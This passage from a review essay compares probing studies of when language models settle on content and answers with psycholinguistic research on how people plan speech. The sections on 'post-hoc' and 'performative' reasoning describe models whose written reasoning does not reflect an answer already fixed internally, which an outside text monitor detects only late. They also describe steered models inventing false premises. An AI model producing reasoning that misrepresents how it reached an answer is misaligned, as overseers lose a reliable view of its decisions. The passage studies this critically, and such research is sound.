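where a is an early code, b is a later code, and the sum runs over all pairs. Suppose there are two codes of each kind, all equally common. If the early code always determines the later one, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 80% of the time, it is about 0.28 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is 0.

The researchers trained small models on artificial tasks. On an invented grammar, where mostly local rules determine which token can come next, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, the prompt lists connections between numbered points, and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2, for example "1 11 8 2". The mutual information did not steadily decline on this task. In the short version, the states before the answer contained more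 information about the second intermediate point (8) than about the first (11). The model may have worked backwards from the goal, as a person might.

The prompts also contained a second correct route and a decoy. When an ordinarily trained model solved a short problem, its states before the answer shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route it did not write as with the decoy. On longer problems, where it found a correct route only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45. This is better evidence of work in advance than a topic recovered from the model's states, because the decoy is also in the prompt and the model has to connect the points before it can treat a correct route differently from a wrong one.

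But the results only concern relative amounts, because the researchers divide each value by the largest one in the same analysis. They also say that they don't regard mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The later states could share information with the earlier ones because both depend on the same prompt, even if the model doesn't use the earlier computation to produce the later tokens.

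They also don't measure how far ahead a model computes when it writes ordinary prose. On text from the web, they tested only which earlier states are most informative about the next tokens, and found that these were in the last layers and at the 16 most recent tokens. They do show that short-sightedness isn't a fixed property of language models, because a model trained on a task that requires looking ahead can do so. They don't show how often writing an essay requires looking ahead.

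### Plans that change along the way

A weak signal at the end of the prompt could also mean that a model starts with one plan and then switches to another. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, propose a reason why this might happen. Language models write somewhat differently from people, so a prompt written by a person is slightly unfamiliar to them. In the researchers' account, a model weighs possible responses s to a prompt I in a subject area φ as follows:

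P(s | I, φ) ∝ P(I | s, φ) × P(s | φ)

The first factor on the right represents how well a response fits the prompt, and the second represents how common such responses are in general. If the prompt is unfamiliar, many responses seem to fit it about equally well, so the second factor dominates and the model starts with a typical response. As the model writes, the context fills up with its own text, which is more familiar. The first factor then becomes more decisive, and the plan moves towards a response that fits the prompt. An observer who read the first plan correctly would therefore still be wrong about the later tokens.

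To test this, Yan and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B guess the heights of random British people, 60 guesses in a row. They recorded 69 sequences from each model, each starting from a different number, and used regressions to predict later guesses from hidden states. As expected, the predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or nearly three guesses, the predictions improved as the sequence went on. The share of variance explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and approached 1 for Qwen.

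They interpret this as a plan that stabilizes. But the cause could be greedy decoding, which they used and which often makes models fall into repeating patterns. Once a list of numbers repeats, anyone can predict the next few without reading a plan. The instructions called for independent guesses, but the study has no predictor that uses only the preceding numbers. The regressions also had thousands of inputs and only 69 examples, and the researchers describe their scores as goodness of fit and mention no held-out sequences.

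In the second experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, and then a list of 64 numbers they had generated themselves. The account predicts that the first new number will be more biased after the real list than after the model's own. This was clearly true for Llama in some cases. When the true mean was 10, its first number averaged −1.9 after the real list and 9.4 after its own. When the true mean was −30, however, the average was further off after its own list (−34.3) than after the real one (−31.8). For Qwen, the two averages did not differ significantly at any of the seven means.

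Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested free text. Their idea is still a useful warning that a model may have planned a response even if the end can't be predicted from the beginning, because it may have revised the plan along the way. The same is true of people, who can add to a message after they start to speak.

### How speakers put things in order

Order is the part of macroplanning that psycholinguists can observe most easily, and Levelt wrote a paper about it, *The speaker's linearization problem* (1981). Order matters because listeners draw conclusions from it. "She married and became pregnant" suggests a different sequence of events from "She became pregnant and married", although both state the same two facts.

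In 1975, Charlotte Linde and William Labov asked New Yorkers to describe the layout of their apartments. More than 95% took the listener on a tour, as if walking through the rooms, according to Taylor and Tversky (1996) in *Perspective in Spatial Descriptions*. Emmorey and Falgier quote one speaker who opened the front door, passed a small closet and entered the foyer, then pointed out a living room on the left and a dining room on the right. Where the route divided, speakers described one branch to its end and then jumped back to the junction for the next. Nobody walking through an apartment could jump back like that, so the tour is a way of organising the description rather than a memory of a walk.

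*Linearization in Describing Spatial Networks* (Levelt, 1982) studied this under controlled conditions. Fifty-three people each described 53 networks of coloured dots, joined by horizontal and vertical lines, so that a listener could draw them. In one network, a line led up from a grey dot to a red one. From the red dot, one branch led left to pink and then blue, and another led right to yellow and then green. A typical speaker went from grey to red to pink to blue, said "back again to red", and continued with yellow and green.

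Three rules accounted for most of the order:

- **Stay connected.** Describe a dot next to the current one if possible. Nobody broke this rule in any of the seven networks that consisted of a single line.
- **Return to the latest unfinished junction.** One network had seven junctions nested inside each other. Of the 33 speakers who always jumped back from the end of a branch, only three ever returned to the junctions in a different order. Another 16 went back step by step through the dots they had already mentioned, and they never deviated.
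- **Take the shorter branch first.** If one branch has one dot and the other has two, starting with the shorter one means having to remember the junction for one dot instead of two. Speakers strongly preferred this order in most of the networks that tested it.

Loops were harder. The speakers who jumped back followed the predicted order in 65% of their descriptions of loops, while the others did so in only half. Levelt also mentions people who described their living rooms by moving their gaze along the walls and forgot the furniture in the middle.

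The third rule is the most relevant to planning. Speakers who choose the shorter branch must have considered both branches before describing either, so what comes later in the description affects what they say now. However, none of the rules requires a complete outline. Levelt wrote a small program that produces such descriptions one step at a time and stores only the junctions it still has to return to. An orderly description can therefore come from a few local rules and a record of those junctions. The speakers also had the network on the table in front of them, so they could look at what came next instead of remembering it.

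Some of the order may come from how speakers remember the material, rather than from preparing to speak. Taylor and Tversky had students study maps of a town, an amusement park or a convention centre, and then both describe and draw them from memory. The students grouped and ordered the landmarks in much the same way in both tasks, whichever one they had expected, and Taylor and Tversky infer that the organisation is in people's memory. They also found that tours are less universal than the apartment study suggested, since many people described the maps as if from above or mixed the two perspectives.

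### Hesitant and fluent phases

When the information isn't laid out in front of them, speakers need time to select and order it. Levelt's *Speaking* (1989) reviews research that tried to detect this planning from pauses alone. Henderson, Goldman-Eisler and Skarbek (1966) plotted speech as a line that moves right while the person talks and up while the person is silent. The line seemed to alternate between steep stretches, with many pauses, and flat ones, with few. The researchers suggested that speakers plan what to say next during the hesitant phase and say it during the fluent one.

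Butterworth (1975) linked these phases to content. Readers divided transcripts into ideas, and where they agreed that a new idea began, a new cycle of hesitant and then fluent speech tended to begin too. Beattie (1980) analysed recordings of teachers and students in which one person spoke for more than 30 seconds. The cycles lasted 22 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 16 seconds.

Jaffe, Breskin and Gerstman (1972), and later Power (1983), objected that such cycles could arise by chance. A hundred coin tosses will include stretches with many heads and stretches with few, and on a graph these can look like a rhythm. If hesitant and fluent phases each lasted 11 seconds on average and ended at random moments, the cycles would average 22 seconds with a standard deviation of about 15.6. Beattie found almost exactly these figures, so the timing of the cycles provides no evidence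 of a regular rhythm.

Beattie's best reply to the chance explanation is a sentence-ordering test, which doesn't depend on timing. People received transcripts of successive sentences from the recordings in scrambled order and had to restore the original order. They found this significantly easier for sentences from the same cycle than for sentences on either side of a boundary between cycles. Chance fluctuations in pausing would be unrelated to meaning, so the phases can't be entirely random. Levelt considers the chance explanation less likely for this reason, but warns that cycles should appear only when working out what to say takes effort.

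The experiment supports the claim that people hesitate more when they move on to something new, which is more modest than the claim that planning has a rhythm. Other studies suggest that they hesitate partly because they are deciding what to say. Goldman-Eisler (1968) found that speakers were more fluent when they described a cartoon than when they interpreted it. In a study by Good and Butterworth (1980), people giving directions were silent for 37% of the time when the route was unfamiliar and 33% when it was their route from home to work. When they described the familiar route again, they were silent for 27% of the time, and a smaller proportion of their pauses interrupted a clause.

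Repetition makes both the content and the words easier to find, so the last comparison can't separate the two effects. A pause also doesn't show what the speaker is preparing. Twenty seconds of fluent speech might follow from a detailed plan or from a single idea that the speaker develops while talking.

### Outlines before writing

Researchers can test whether planning helps writers by asking only some of them to plan. Ronald Kellogg (1988) had students write letters with or without first preparing an outline. Those who made an outline wrote better letters, but starting with a rough draft instead of a polished one did not improve the results. In a second experiment, making an outline mentally also improved the letters. Kellogg proposed that without an outline, writers have to choose, arrange and phrase their ideas all at once, which overloads their attention.

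This is the most direct evidence that people can benefit from arranging their points in advance. It doesn't show how often they do so without instructions. People also have far more time to prepare a letter than a turn in conversation, where Ana has a few seconds to decide how to persuade Ben to see the film.

The relevant comparison for hidden states is a person's mental outline, because the person has no written outline to consult. If a language model writes out an outline and then an essay, the order of the points is in the text, and the model can use it at every later token. The model doesn't need to have held that order internally before writing the outline.

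### Boundaries in speech and in text

Speakers pause more when they start on a new point, and Gemma's hidden states begin to reveal the next topic at the blank line between paragraphs. In both cases, much of the preparation seems to be for the next segment rather than the whole.

The resemblance is looser than it appears. A speaker's pause is a sign of effort but contains no information about the next point, whereas the decoded states contain that information but give no sign of effort. This is because an ordinary language model runs every token through the same layers, whether it is a blank line or a comma. Speakers can delay until they are ready, but a model about to write a paragraph can't unless it produces extra text first.

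Speakers can also prepare the next point while they are still talking about the current one, and an absence of pauses would not rule this out. Gemma's states before the blank line showed little sign of such an overlap. But the experiment used unrelated topics, so information about monster trucks would not have helped the model write about housework. A better test would apply the same decoder to persuasive texts, where what one paragraph says often has to prepare for the point made in the next.

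### The missing evidence for order

None of the model studies shows that a model holds an order of points before it starts to write. The TAE ParaScope recovers roughly what the next paragraph is about, but the outlines are too poor to show a sequence. The path-finding models do represent later steps in advance, but the steps of a route have only one possible order, since point 8 can't come before point 11 if the start connects only to 11. Ana, however, could have mentioned the Sunday deadline before the actress. Her choice to mention the actress first is what Levelt means by ordering.

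A convincing experiment would need prompts that leave the order open, such as a request for three reasons to visit Lisbon. Researchers could collect responses that mention both the food and the weather, and train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict which comes first. The probe would have to beat a baseline that uses only the prompt's text, because a prompt from someone who loves cooking makes food the likely opening. It would also have to predict the order of the second and third points among responses that start with the same point, or it might only be predicting the opening words.

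Finding the order of a response's points in the hidden states before the first word would not imply that the model follows an outline. Levelt's speakers produced well-ordered descriptions by choosing the next step and remembering what they had left unfinished, and a model can use the text it has already written to determine which reasons remain. To distinguish following an outline from choosing each point along the way, researchers would have to change the represented order before the first word and check whether the model then makes the same points in a different sequence.

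## The final answer before the reasoning: model probes and recordings of people preparing to reply

A final answer is easier to look for than an outline because it is a single item and researchers can agree on whether they have found it. In Dong and colleagues' multiple-choice task, only one short sentence separated the prompt from the answer. Newer studies probe models that write paragraphs of reasoning first, and their results differ on when the answer is settled. In some studies, researchers could decode the answer before the reasoning began, while in others they could do so only just before the model wrote it. Psycholinguists also disagree about how early people prepare a reply while someone else is still talking.

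### Answers readable before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters four kinds of question, each with two possible answers. The questions asked whether a statement about history contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from its premises, whether some behaviour was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the hidden state at the colon.

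Their *difference-of-means probe* needs no training beyond taking averages. For each task, they averaged the states for the training questions that the model went on to answer with "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = (average state before "yes") − (average state before "no")

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2). Then w would be (2, −1). If one new question has the state (4, 1) and another has (1, 3), their states' cosine similarities with w are 0.76 and −0.14, so the probe ranks the first question as more likely to get a "yes". The researchers shuffled which option was A and which was B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

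The table averages their results over the five models. The last column gives the change in accuracy when the models reasoned instead of answering directly.

| Task | Average AUC | Range across models | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 | +1.2 |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
| Sport | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 | +9.4 |
| Logic | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 | +9.7 |

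The near-perfect scores on the first two tasks are remarkable because the models sampled their reasoning. No probe could have scored this well if random differences in wording had often changed the answer. The models also got between 12% and 33% of the anachronism questions wrong after reasoning, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored much lower. The probe must detect which answer the particular model tends toward, even when that answer is wrong. The wording of a question may also predict which mistakes a model will make, but there is no text-only baseline to test this.

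Cox and colleagues explain the probes' weaker scores on logic by saying that the models work out those answers during the reasoning. This fits the averages only roughly, because reasoning helped almost as much on sport, where the probes did far better. Gemma 2 9B, the model whose accuracy on logic rose most with reasoning (from 65.4% to 89.6%), also had the best logic probe.

The researchers also tested how much the answers depended on the written reasoning. Replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the answers mostly did not depend on it. But replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model. The early answer therefore seems to be a default that contrary reasoning in the text can override, which is a weaker commitment than the researchers' term "pre-committed"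 suggests.

#### What steering does to the reasoning

To test whether the direction w influences answers, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a multiple of w to its hidden states, pushing "yes" towards "no" and the reverse. This changed more answers than adding vectors of the same size in random directions at right angles to w. The random vectors also changed many answers, levelling off at about half, as expected if the model could no longer do the task and was guessing between two options.

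Steering changed the written reasoning in two main ways. In what the researchers call *confabulation*, the model invents a fact that supports the new answer. Asked whether a sentence about Lionel Messi was plausible, one model normally stated a true premise and answered correctly, but when steered it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and gave the opposite answer. In *non-entailment*, the model states correct facts but draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Stronger steering produced more reasoning with both false premises and an illogical conclusion.

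Confabulation may not be evidence of backward planning, in which the answer shapes the words that lead up to it, because the direction may not represent an answer. When the researchers converted it into words, they found general concepts such as "impossible". A model pushed towards "this is plausible" would naturally write that Messi plays basketball, whether or not it had an answer in mind. As in the experiments on length, they also steered at every token, including the answer, so the effect need not come from the state before the reasoning. In the one reasoning model they tested, the probe had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

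#### A car wash 100 metres away

In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) studied a single question, whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses, and letting it reason at length hardly helped.

Jo read the model's states with an *activation oracle*, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about hidden states. On states from just before the model gave its recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68%). On states from unrelated prompts about recipes or philosophy, its answer was "walk" 17% of the time.

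This is weak evidence of an early commitment. The oracle read "walk" at the start of only 6 of the 16 responses that recommended walking, and the later increase was not statistically significant. More importantly, it read "walk" just before the recommendation in 10 of those 16 responses but also in 5 of the 6 that recommended driving, so its readings did not distinguish the two outcomes. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default, which long reasoning occasionally overrides. But the states may only reflect that the question is about a very short distance, which the unrelated prompts do not control for. The oracle's readings also depended on how Jo phrased the question. When the tokens it could read included the stated recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if Jo offered a choice between walking and driving, but in only 2 of 16 if Jo asked what answer the model was going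 to give.

#### Reasoning after the answer is clear

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked answers through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer from an unfinished piece of reasoning:

- An **attention probe** takes a weighted average of the hidden states at all tokens so far and predicts the answer from it. The probe learns which tokens deserve the most weight.
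- **Forced answering** cuts the model off and makes it choose an option immediately.
- A **monitor**, which is another language model, reads the text so far and names the answer that the model has indicated, if any.

If the first two methods find the answer long before the monitor does, the model is writing as if the question were still open. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning.

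On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall, the attention probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

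In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident at the first step and stayed so to the end. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe's output hardly changed. But on a question about Python, the probe became 90% confident in an answer that was right for an old version of the language. The model then wrote that the question was about the newer version, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

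Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut token use on MMLU by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the rest of the reasoning rarely improved the answer on these questions. "Performative" may still be too strong a word, since a person who is 90% sure can have good reason to check the other options.

### Answers readable only at the end

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model on twelve tasks. They had trained the smaller model on these tasks so that its reasoning would be short and decisive. Their probe predicts the final answer by passing a single hidden state through a small network and then through the model's own output layer.

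In one task, Parity, the models had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, which they did by counting. When the trained model had counted all but the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51, about chance. Right after the last digit, this rose to 0.97. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.51 to 0.94. In another task, where the model had to decide whether two points in a network are connected, the probe could read the answer only once the model had written out a complete path or loop.

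Parity is a harsh test because an answer cannot be nearly correct. A model that had estimated the count to within one would have made progress, but a probe for "even" or "odd" would still do no better than chance. The result therefore shows that the precise answer was not readable, though the model may have partly worked it out.

On commonsense questions and MMLU, a probe could often read the answer within the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues call this a rough "gist" because the early readings were less accurate than Qwen3-32B's answers without reasoning. That comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, since it uses one state at one layer, while a model answering directly can use all its layers and the whole prompt. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from information the probe misses.

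Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the words of the reasoning. For the next two tokens, the probe's top five guesses included the actual token more than half the time, but accuracy was lower for later tokens, except on tasks with very regular reasoning. They conclude that the models are short-sighted. They still used the early signal to decide when to skip reasoning. With a strict confidence threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of the commonsense questions, 12.4% of the MMLU questions and none of the Parity questions, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

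### The final answer or the next name?

When a model is about to write "The answer is Dee", a probe that predicts "Dee" may be detecting the model's decision or just its next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished between these by looking at places where the model was about to mention a wrong candidate.

Suppose a puzzle has five candidates, Ava, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eli, and the model eventually answers "Dee". Along the way it writes, "Ben breaks the second rule." At the token before "Ben", the researchers train one probe to predict the next name, which is Ben, and another to predict the final answer, which is Dee. Guessing the final answer succeeds one time in five. Guessing the next name succeeds one time in four, because the researchers chose only places where the next name is not the answer. Their measure compares how far each probe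 beats guessing:

gap = [accuracy for next name − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for final answer − 1/K]

where K is the number of candidates. If the first probe is right in 90% of such puzzles and the second in 30%, the gap is (0.90 − 0.25) − (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.55. A positive gap means that the next name is easier to read than the final answer, and a negative one means the opposite.

The researchers applied this to artificial puzzles in which every candidate plays the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. They analysed only puzzles that the model solved, at points where it had not yet named the answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe identified the next name 96.6% of the time (23.4% for guessing) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (18.6% for guessing). The improvement over guessing was about 70 percentage points larger for the next name than for the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B,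 this difference was about 58 points.

The probe could predict the final answer only shortly before Qwen wrote it in its conclusion. Its accuracy was at chance (18.2%) sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared there, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Probing only the last of these positions would have made the decision look firm.

Han and colleagues also replaced the hidden state just before one name with the state from just before another. The model then wrote the second name next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement. So these states strongly influence the next name but apparently not the final answer. Their influence on the next name is unsurprising, because the state before a word has to contain whatever the model needs to write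 it.

The pattern reversed on MMLU. With an attention probe like that of Boppana and colleagues, the final answer of Qwen3-8B was much easier to read than the next option it would mention (a gap of −0.40). Even before the model had referred to any option, the probe beat a constant guess by 40 percentage points. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12% of the time. So a probe can read the model's eventual answer early on these questions. The exact size of the gap means less, because the next option keeps changing during a response and is therefore harder to learn than the final answer, which stays the same.

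### Difficulty, format and type of probe

Sorting the questions by whether a model can answer them without writing out intermediate steps resolves most of the disagreement. Early answers appear for recall questions, social judgements and anachronisms, but not for Parity or the artificial puzzles. On the puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time when it had to answer immediately, the same as guessing, and 51.1% of the time with reasoning. Xu and colleagues point to theoretical work that would explain this. Before the first token, a model can perform only as many successive operations as its layers allow, so the answer to a long enough problem cannot yet exist in any form. Writing out steps lets the model build on earlier results.

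"Difficulty" is a slightly misleading name for this, because a model that has learned the date of an obscure treaty can recall it in one pass, even though the question is harder for most people than parity, which a child who can count finds easy. This may also be why answers were readable earlier in larger models in *Reasoning Theater*. In the smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, even MMLU answers could be read with only near-chance accuracy at the start, probably because it has learned fewer facts.

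The answer format explains some of what remains. In Cox and colleagues' study, "no" meant roughly the same thing for every question in a task, for example that a sentence was implausible, so one direction could work for all of them. Option B means something different in every MMLU question, and Boppana and colleagues found that linear probes on single states did no better than chance on MMLU, while attention probes succeeded. But format can't be the main explanation, because Parity also has only two possible answers, and MMLU and GPQA-Diamond both have four options.

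The type of probe also matters, mainly for detecting answers that are already present. Han and colleagues applied a small probe to a single state at the end of MMLU prompts and got 26.6%, against 25% for guessing. Their attention probe did find an early answer in Qwen3-8B, so the small probe's result doesn't mean the answer was absent. An attention probe can combine many states, which helps if the token that best reveals the answer varies between responses. But the same kind of probe started near chance on GPQA-Diamond, so a better probe doesn't make every answer readable. Han and colleagues tried to separate the effects of task and model by using one type of probe throughout, but they could not complete the comparison because the probe for the next name failed to learn on the artificial puzzles.

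How early a probe can predict a model's decision also depends on how the model has learned to respond. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) gave Qwen3-8B transcripts of group conversations and asked it to decide whether to speak. When the model reasoned first, a probe on its hidden state before the reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.664. A text-only baseline scored 0.631, so the hidden state added almost nothing. After the reasoning, the AUC was 0.976. They also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning, and a probe on its state at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997.

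The second version writes its decision as the very next token, which is the situation Han and colleagues warn about, so its score of 0.997 is not evidence that it looks ahead or commits early. The first version's score of 0.664 is more informative, because it shows that a simple choice between two actions is not necessarily readable in advance if the model normally reasons before making it.

#### How much of a plan is a yes or no?

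An early answer can also reveal little about how much reasoning the model has done. In the problem about Randy's trees, the solution halves 60, subtracts 5 and adds 60. If a probe read "85" from the state at the end of the prompt, that would show that the model had done three steps of arithmetic before writing anything. Reading "yes" in response to "Does Randy have more than 70 trees?" would show much less, because a guess would be right half the time and a rough impression that 60 trees plus some more is a lot would be right more often.

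All the studies above used a fixed set of possible answers, and Xu and colleagues converted ordinary maths problems into multiple-choice questions to get one. Early detection of the right option could therefore reflect a quick impression of which one looks best, without any of the work in the written solution. Such an impression could still guide the reasoning, as the invented facts about Messi suggest, but it specifies only the conclusion, not the steps that lead to it.

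### When people start preparing a reply

In conversation, people usually begin to speak about 200 milliseconds after the other person stops. Yet going from an idea to saying a single common word takes at least 600 milliseconds, and preparing even a simple sentence takes about 1,500. People must therefore start preparing during the other person's turn, and researchers have tried to find out how early.

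Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015), in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, played quiz questions to 24 Dutch speakers and recorded their brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG). Each question had two versions. In the early version, the key word came near the middle, as in "Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?" The late version asked for the same character but mentioned "007" only at the end.

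Participants could think of James Bond as soon as they heard "007", so the early version of the question gave them more time to prepare. On average, they answered 640 milliseconds after the early version ended and 950 milliseconds after the late version ended. So they had done some of their preparation for the early version while they were still listening to the question.

The EEG shows roughly when people began preparing their replies. About 500 milliseconds after the start of the key word, the signal became more positive than at the same point in the other version. In the early version, this happened an average of 2.4 seconds before the question ended. The researchers traced the signal mostly to areas in the left half of the brain, including some associated with retrieving the sounds of words and building syllables.

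A second group of 30 people heard the same questions but only had to remember them. The positive signal was smaller in this group and came mainly from areas linked to attention. Over 90% of these participants said they had automatically tried to think of the answers. The extra activity in the first group therefore probably reflects preparing to say the answer, rather than just finding it. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two groups had different people in them and memorising a question requires more attention to its wording.

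Preparing an answer early may interfere with listening. EEG activity associated with attention to sound also changed once participants had heard enough to answer, which Bögels and colleagues interpret as a switch from listening to preparing. In a follow-up study, *Planning versus comprehension in turn-taking*, Bögels, Casillas and Levinson (2018) found that people who responded quickly showed less anticipatory processing of the question.

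#### Recordings from inside the skull

EEG locates brain activity only approximately. *A speech planning network for interactive language use* (Castellucci, Kovach and colleagues, 2022) recorded from 790 electrodes on the surface of the brain in eight patients being treated for epilepsy or brain tumours. An experimenter asked them questions such as "The opposite of SOFT is what familiar word?", with the key word either near the middle or at the end. The median response time was 495 milliseconds when the key word came near the middle and 782 milliseconds when it came at the end.

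At 20.3% of the electrodes, activity rose right after the key word and generally returned to normal before the patient spoke. Most of these electrodes lay in two neighbouring parts of the left frontal lobe. Only about a quarter of the electrodes that responded to the task did so in more than one of its three phases: listening, planning and speaking.

The researchers then checked whether this activity was specific to speech. Patients pressed a button, made a facial movement such as puckering their lips, repeated a syllable or word, or gave the plural of a noun, such as "feet" for "foot". Of the planning electrodes tested, 18.6% also became more active before a button press, 43.6% before a facial movement, 59.7% before a repetition and 80.7% before a plural. Much of the activity is therefore related to preparing language rather than action in general.

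Quiz questions differ from ordinary conversation, so Castellucci and colleagues also recorded several minutes of free talk with six of the patients. They grouped the electrodes that tended to be active together, once for the tasks and once for the conversation, and only 5 of 200 electrodes changed groups. In conversation, planning activity was highest in the gaps before the patient's turns. The same areas thus seem to prepare replies without a prearranged key word, although the researchers cannot tell what starts the preparation in free conversation.

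A later study, *Neural activity flows through cortical subnetworks during speech production*, by Castellucci, MacKay and colleagues, found smaller networks that become active one after another during preparation and speech. This would fit Levelt's account, in which speakers plan content first, then words, then sounds, but the order alone doesn't show which stage each network performs.

#### What people prepare early

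Predicting the rest of a question can also help people prepare their answer. *Early preparation during turn-taking* (Corps, Crossley and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 30 people answered yes-or-no questions, some with a predictable ending ("Are dogs your favourite animal?") and some without ("Do you enjoy going to the supermarket?"). People answered the predictable questions about 153 milliseconds sooner. Another 30 people heard the same questions and pressed a button when they expected the speaker to finish, and predictability made no significant difference to their timing. So predicting the ending seems to have helped people prepare what to say rather than judge when the speaker would finish.

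Researchers disagree about whether people prepare as early as they can. Corps and colleagues describe a study by Sjerps and Meyer (2015) in which participants tapped their fingers while a recorded voice named a row of pictures, and then named another row themselves. They knew from the first word which row would be theirs. Their tapping got worse only when the voice reached the last picture, which suggests that they put off the demanding part of preparation until then. Bögels and colleagues object that, unlike a normal reply, the participants' turn did not depend on what the voice had said.

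Both sides may be right about different stages. Corps, Lindsay and Pickering (2021) report in *Early preparation during question-answering* that speakers prepare the content of an answer early but not its form. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* similarly reports that people delay getting their speech organs ready. These findings don't fit easily with the EEG study, which found early activity in areas associated with syllables. But EEG locates the source of brain activity imprecisely, and those areas may do other things as well.

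### Reading the preparation, or reading the answer

None of these recordings of preparation identifies the answer. Castellucci and colleagues found activity after the key word that looked much the same whatever the question was about. This makes it a good sign that somebody is preparing to speak, but researchers cannot tell from it whether the person will say "rough" or "two". Model probes can identify an answer, but their output does not show whether the model is preparing anything.

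In *Real-time decoding of question-and-answer speech dialogue using human cortical activity*, Moses, Leonard and colleagues (2019) used electrodes on the surface of the brain to identify people's spoken answers. Their system picked the right answer from a fixed set up to 61% of the time, compared with 7% for guessing. It first detected that the person was speaking and then identified what they were saying, so the result shows that an answer can be decoded while the person is producing it, but not that it could be decoded seconds earlier. A probe applied just as a model writes its answer has the same limitation.

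This system also identified the question from the listener's brain activity, with up to 76% accuracy, and gave more weight to answers that made sense in reply, which improved its predictions significantly. A prompt helps a model probe in the same way, so decoding a person's answer before speech would need the same control as a probe, a baseline that predicts the answer from the question alone.

| Method | When the signal appears | What it reads out |
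|---|---|---|
| Probe before the reasoning (Cox and colleagues) | Before the first word, if reasoning adds little | Which of two answers |
| Attention probe (Boppana and colleagues) | Near the start for recall, gradually for hard science | Which of four answers |
| Probe at every token (Xu and colleagues) | After the last digit, for Parity | Which of two answers |
| EEG (Bögels and colleagues) | About 0.5 seconds after the key word | That the person is preparing a reply |
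| Electrodes on the brain (Castellucci and colleagues) | Right after the key word | That the person is preparing speech, and where |
| Response times (Corps and colleagues) | Only when the person replies | That some preparation happened earlier |
| Electrodes on the brain (Moses and colleagues) | While the person speaks | Which answer from a fixed set |

The times in the table have no common scale. A person hears the question gradually and can prepare during its remaining 2.4 seconds. A model's preparation is measured in tokens and layers, and the probes in these studies are applied at the end of the prompt or later. But a model also computes a state at "007", before it has processed the rest of the question. If a probe could decode "James Bond" from that state, the model would resemble the quiz players more closely than if the answer could be decoded only at the question mark.

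The quiz questions also call for the kind of answer that is easiest to find early. "James Bond" and "rough" are answers that people either know or don't, much like the answers to MMLU questions. These experiments don't show when people settle on an answer that they have to work out. For example, someone who has to count the vowels in a sentence can prepare to count, but can't know the total beforehand.

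Once researchers know where preparation happens, they can interfere with it. Castellucci, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulation of caudal inferior and middle frontal gyri disrupts planning*, applied electric current to patients' brains during an interactive speech task. Stimulating motor areas made pronunciation worse, while stimulating certain frontal sites led to errors that seemed to come from planning. Responses also became slower or faster, depending on the site. These results are stronger evidence than the recordings that these areas help prepare a reply, but the stimulation is more like a push in a random direction than a push along w. It can show that preparation has gone wrong, but not what the person was about to say.

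## Changing hidden states to test whether the model uses them

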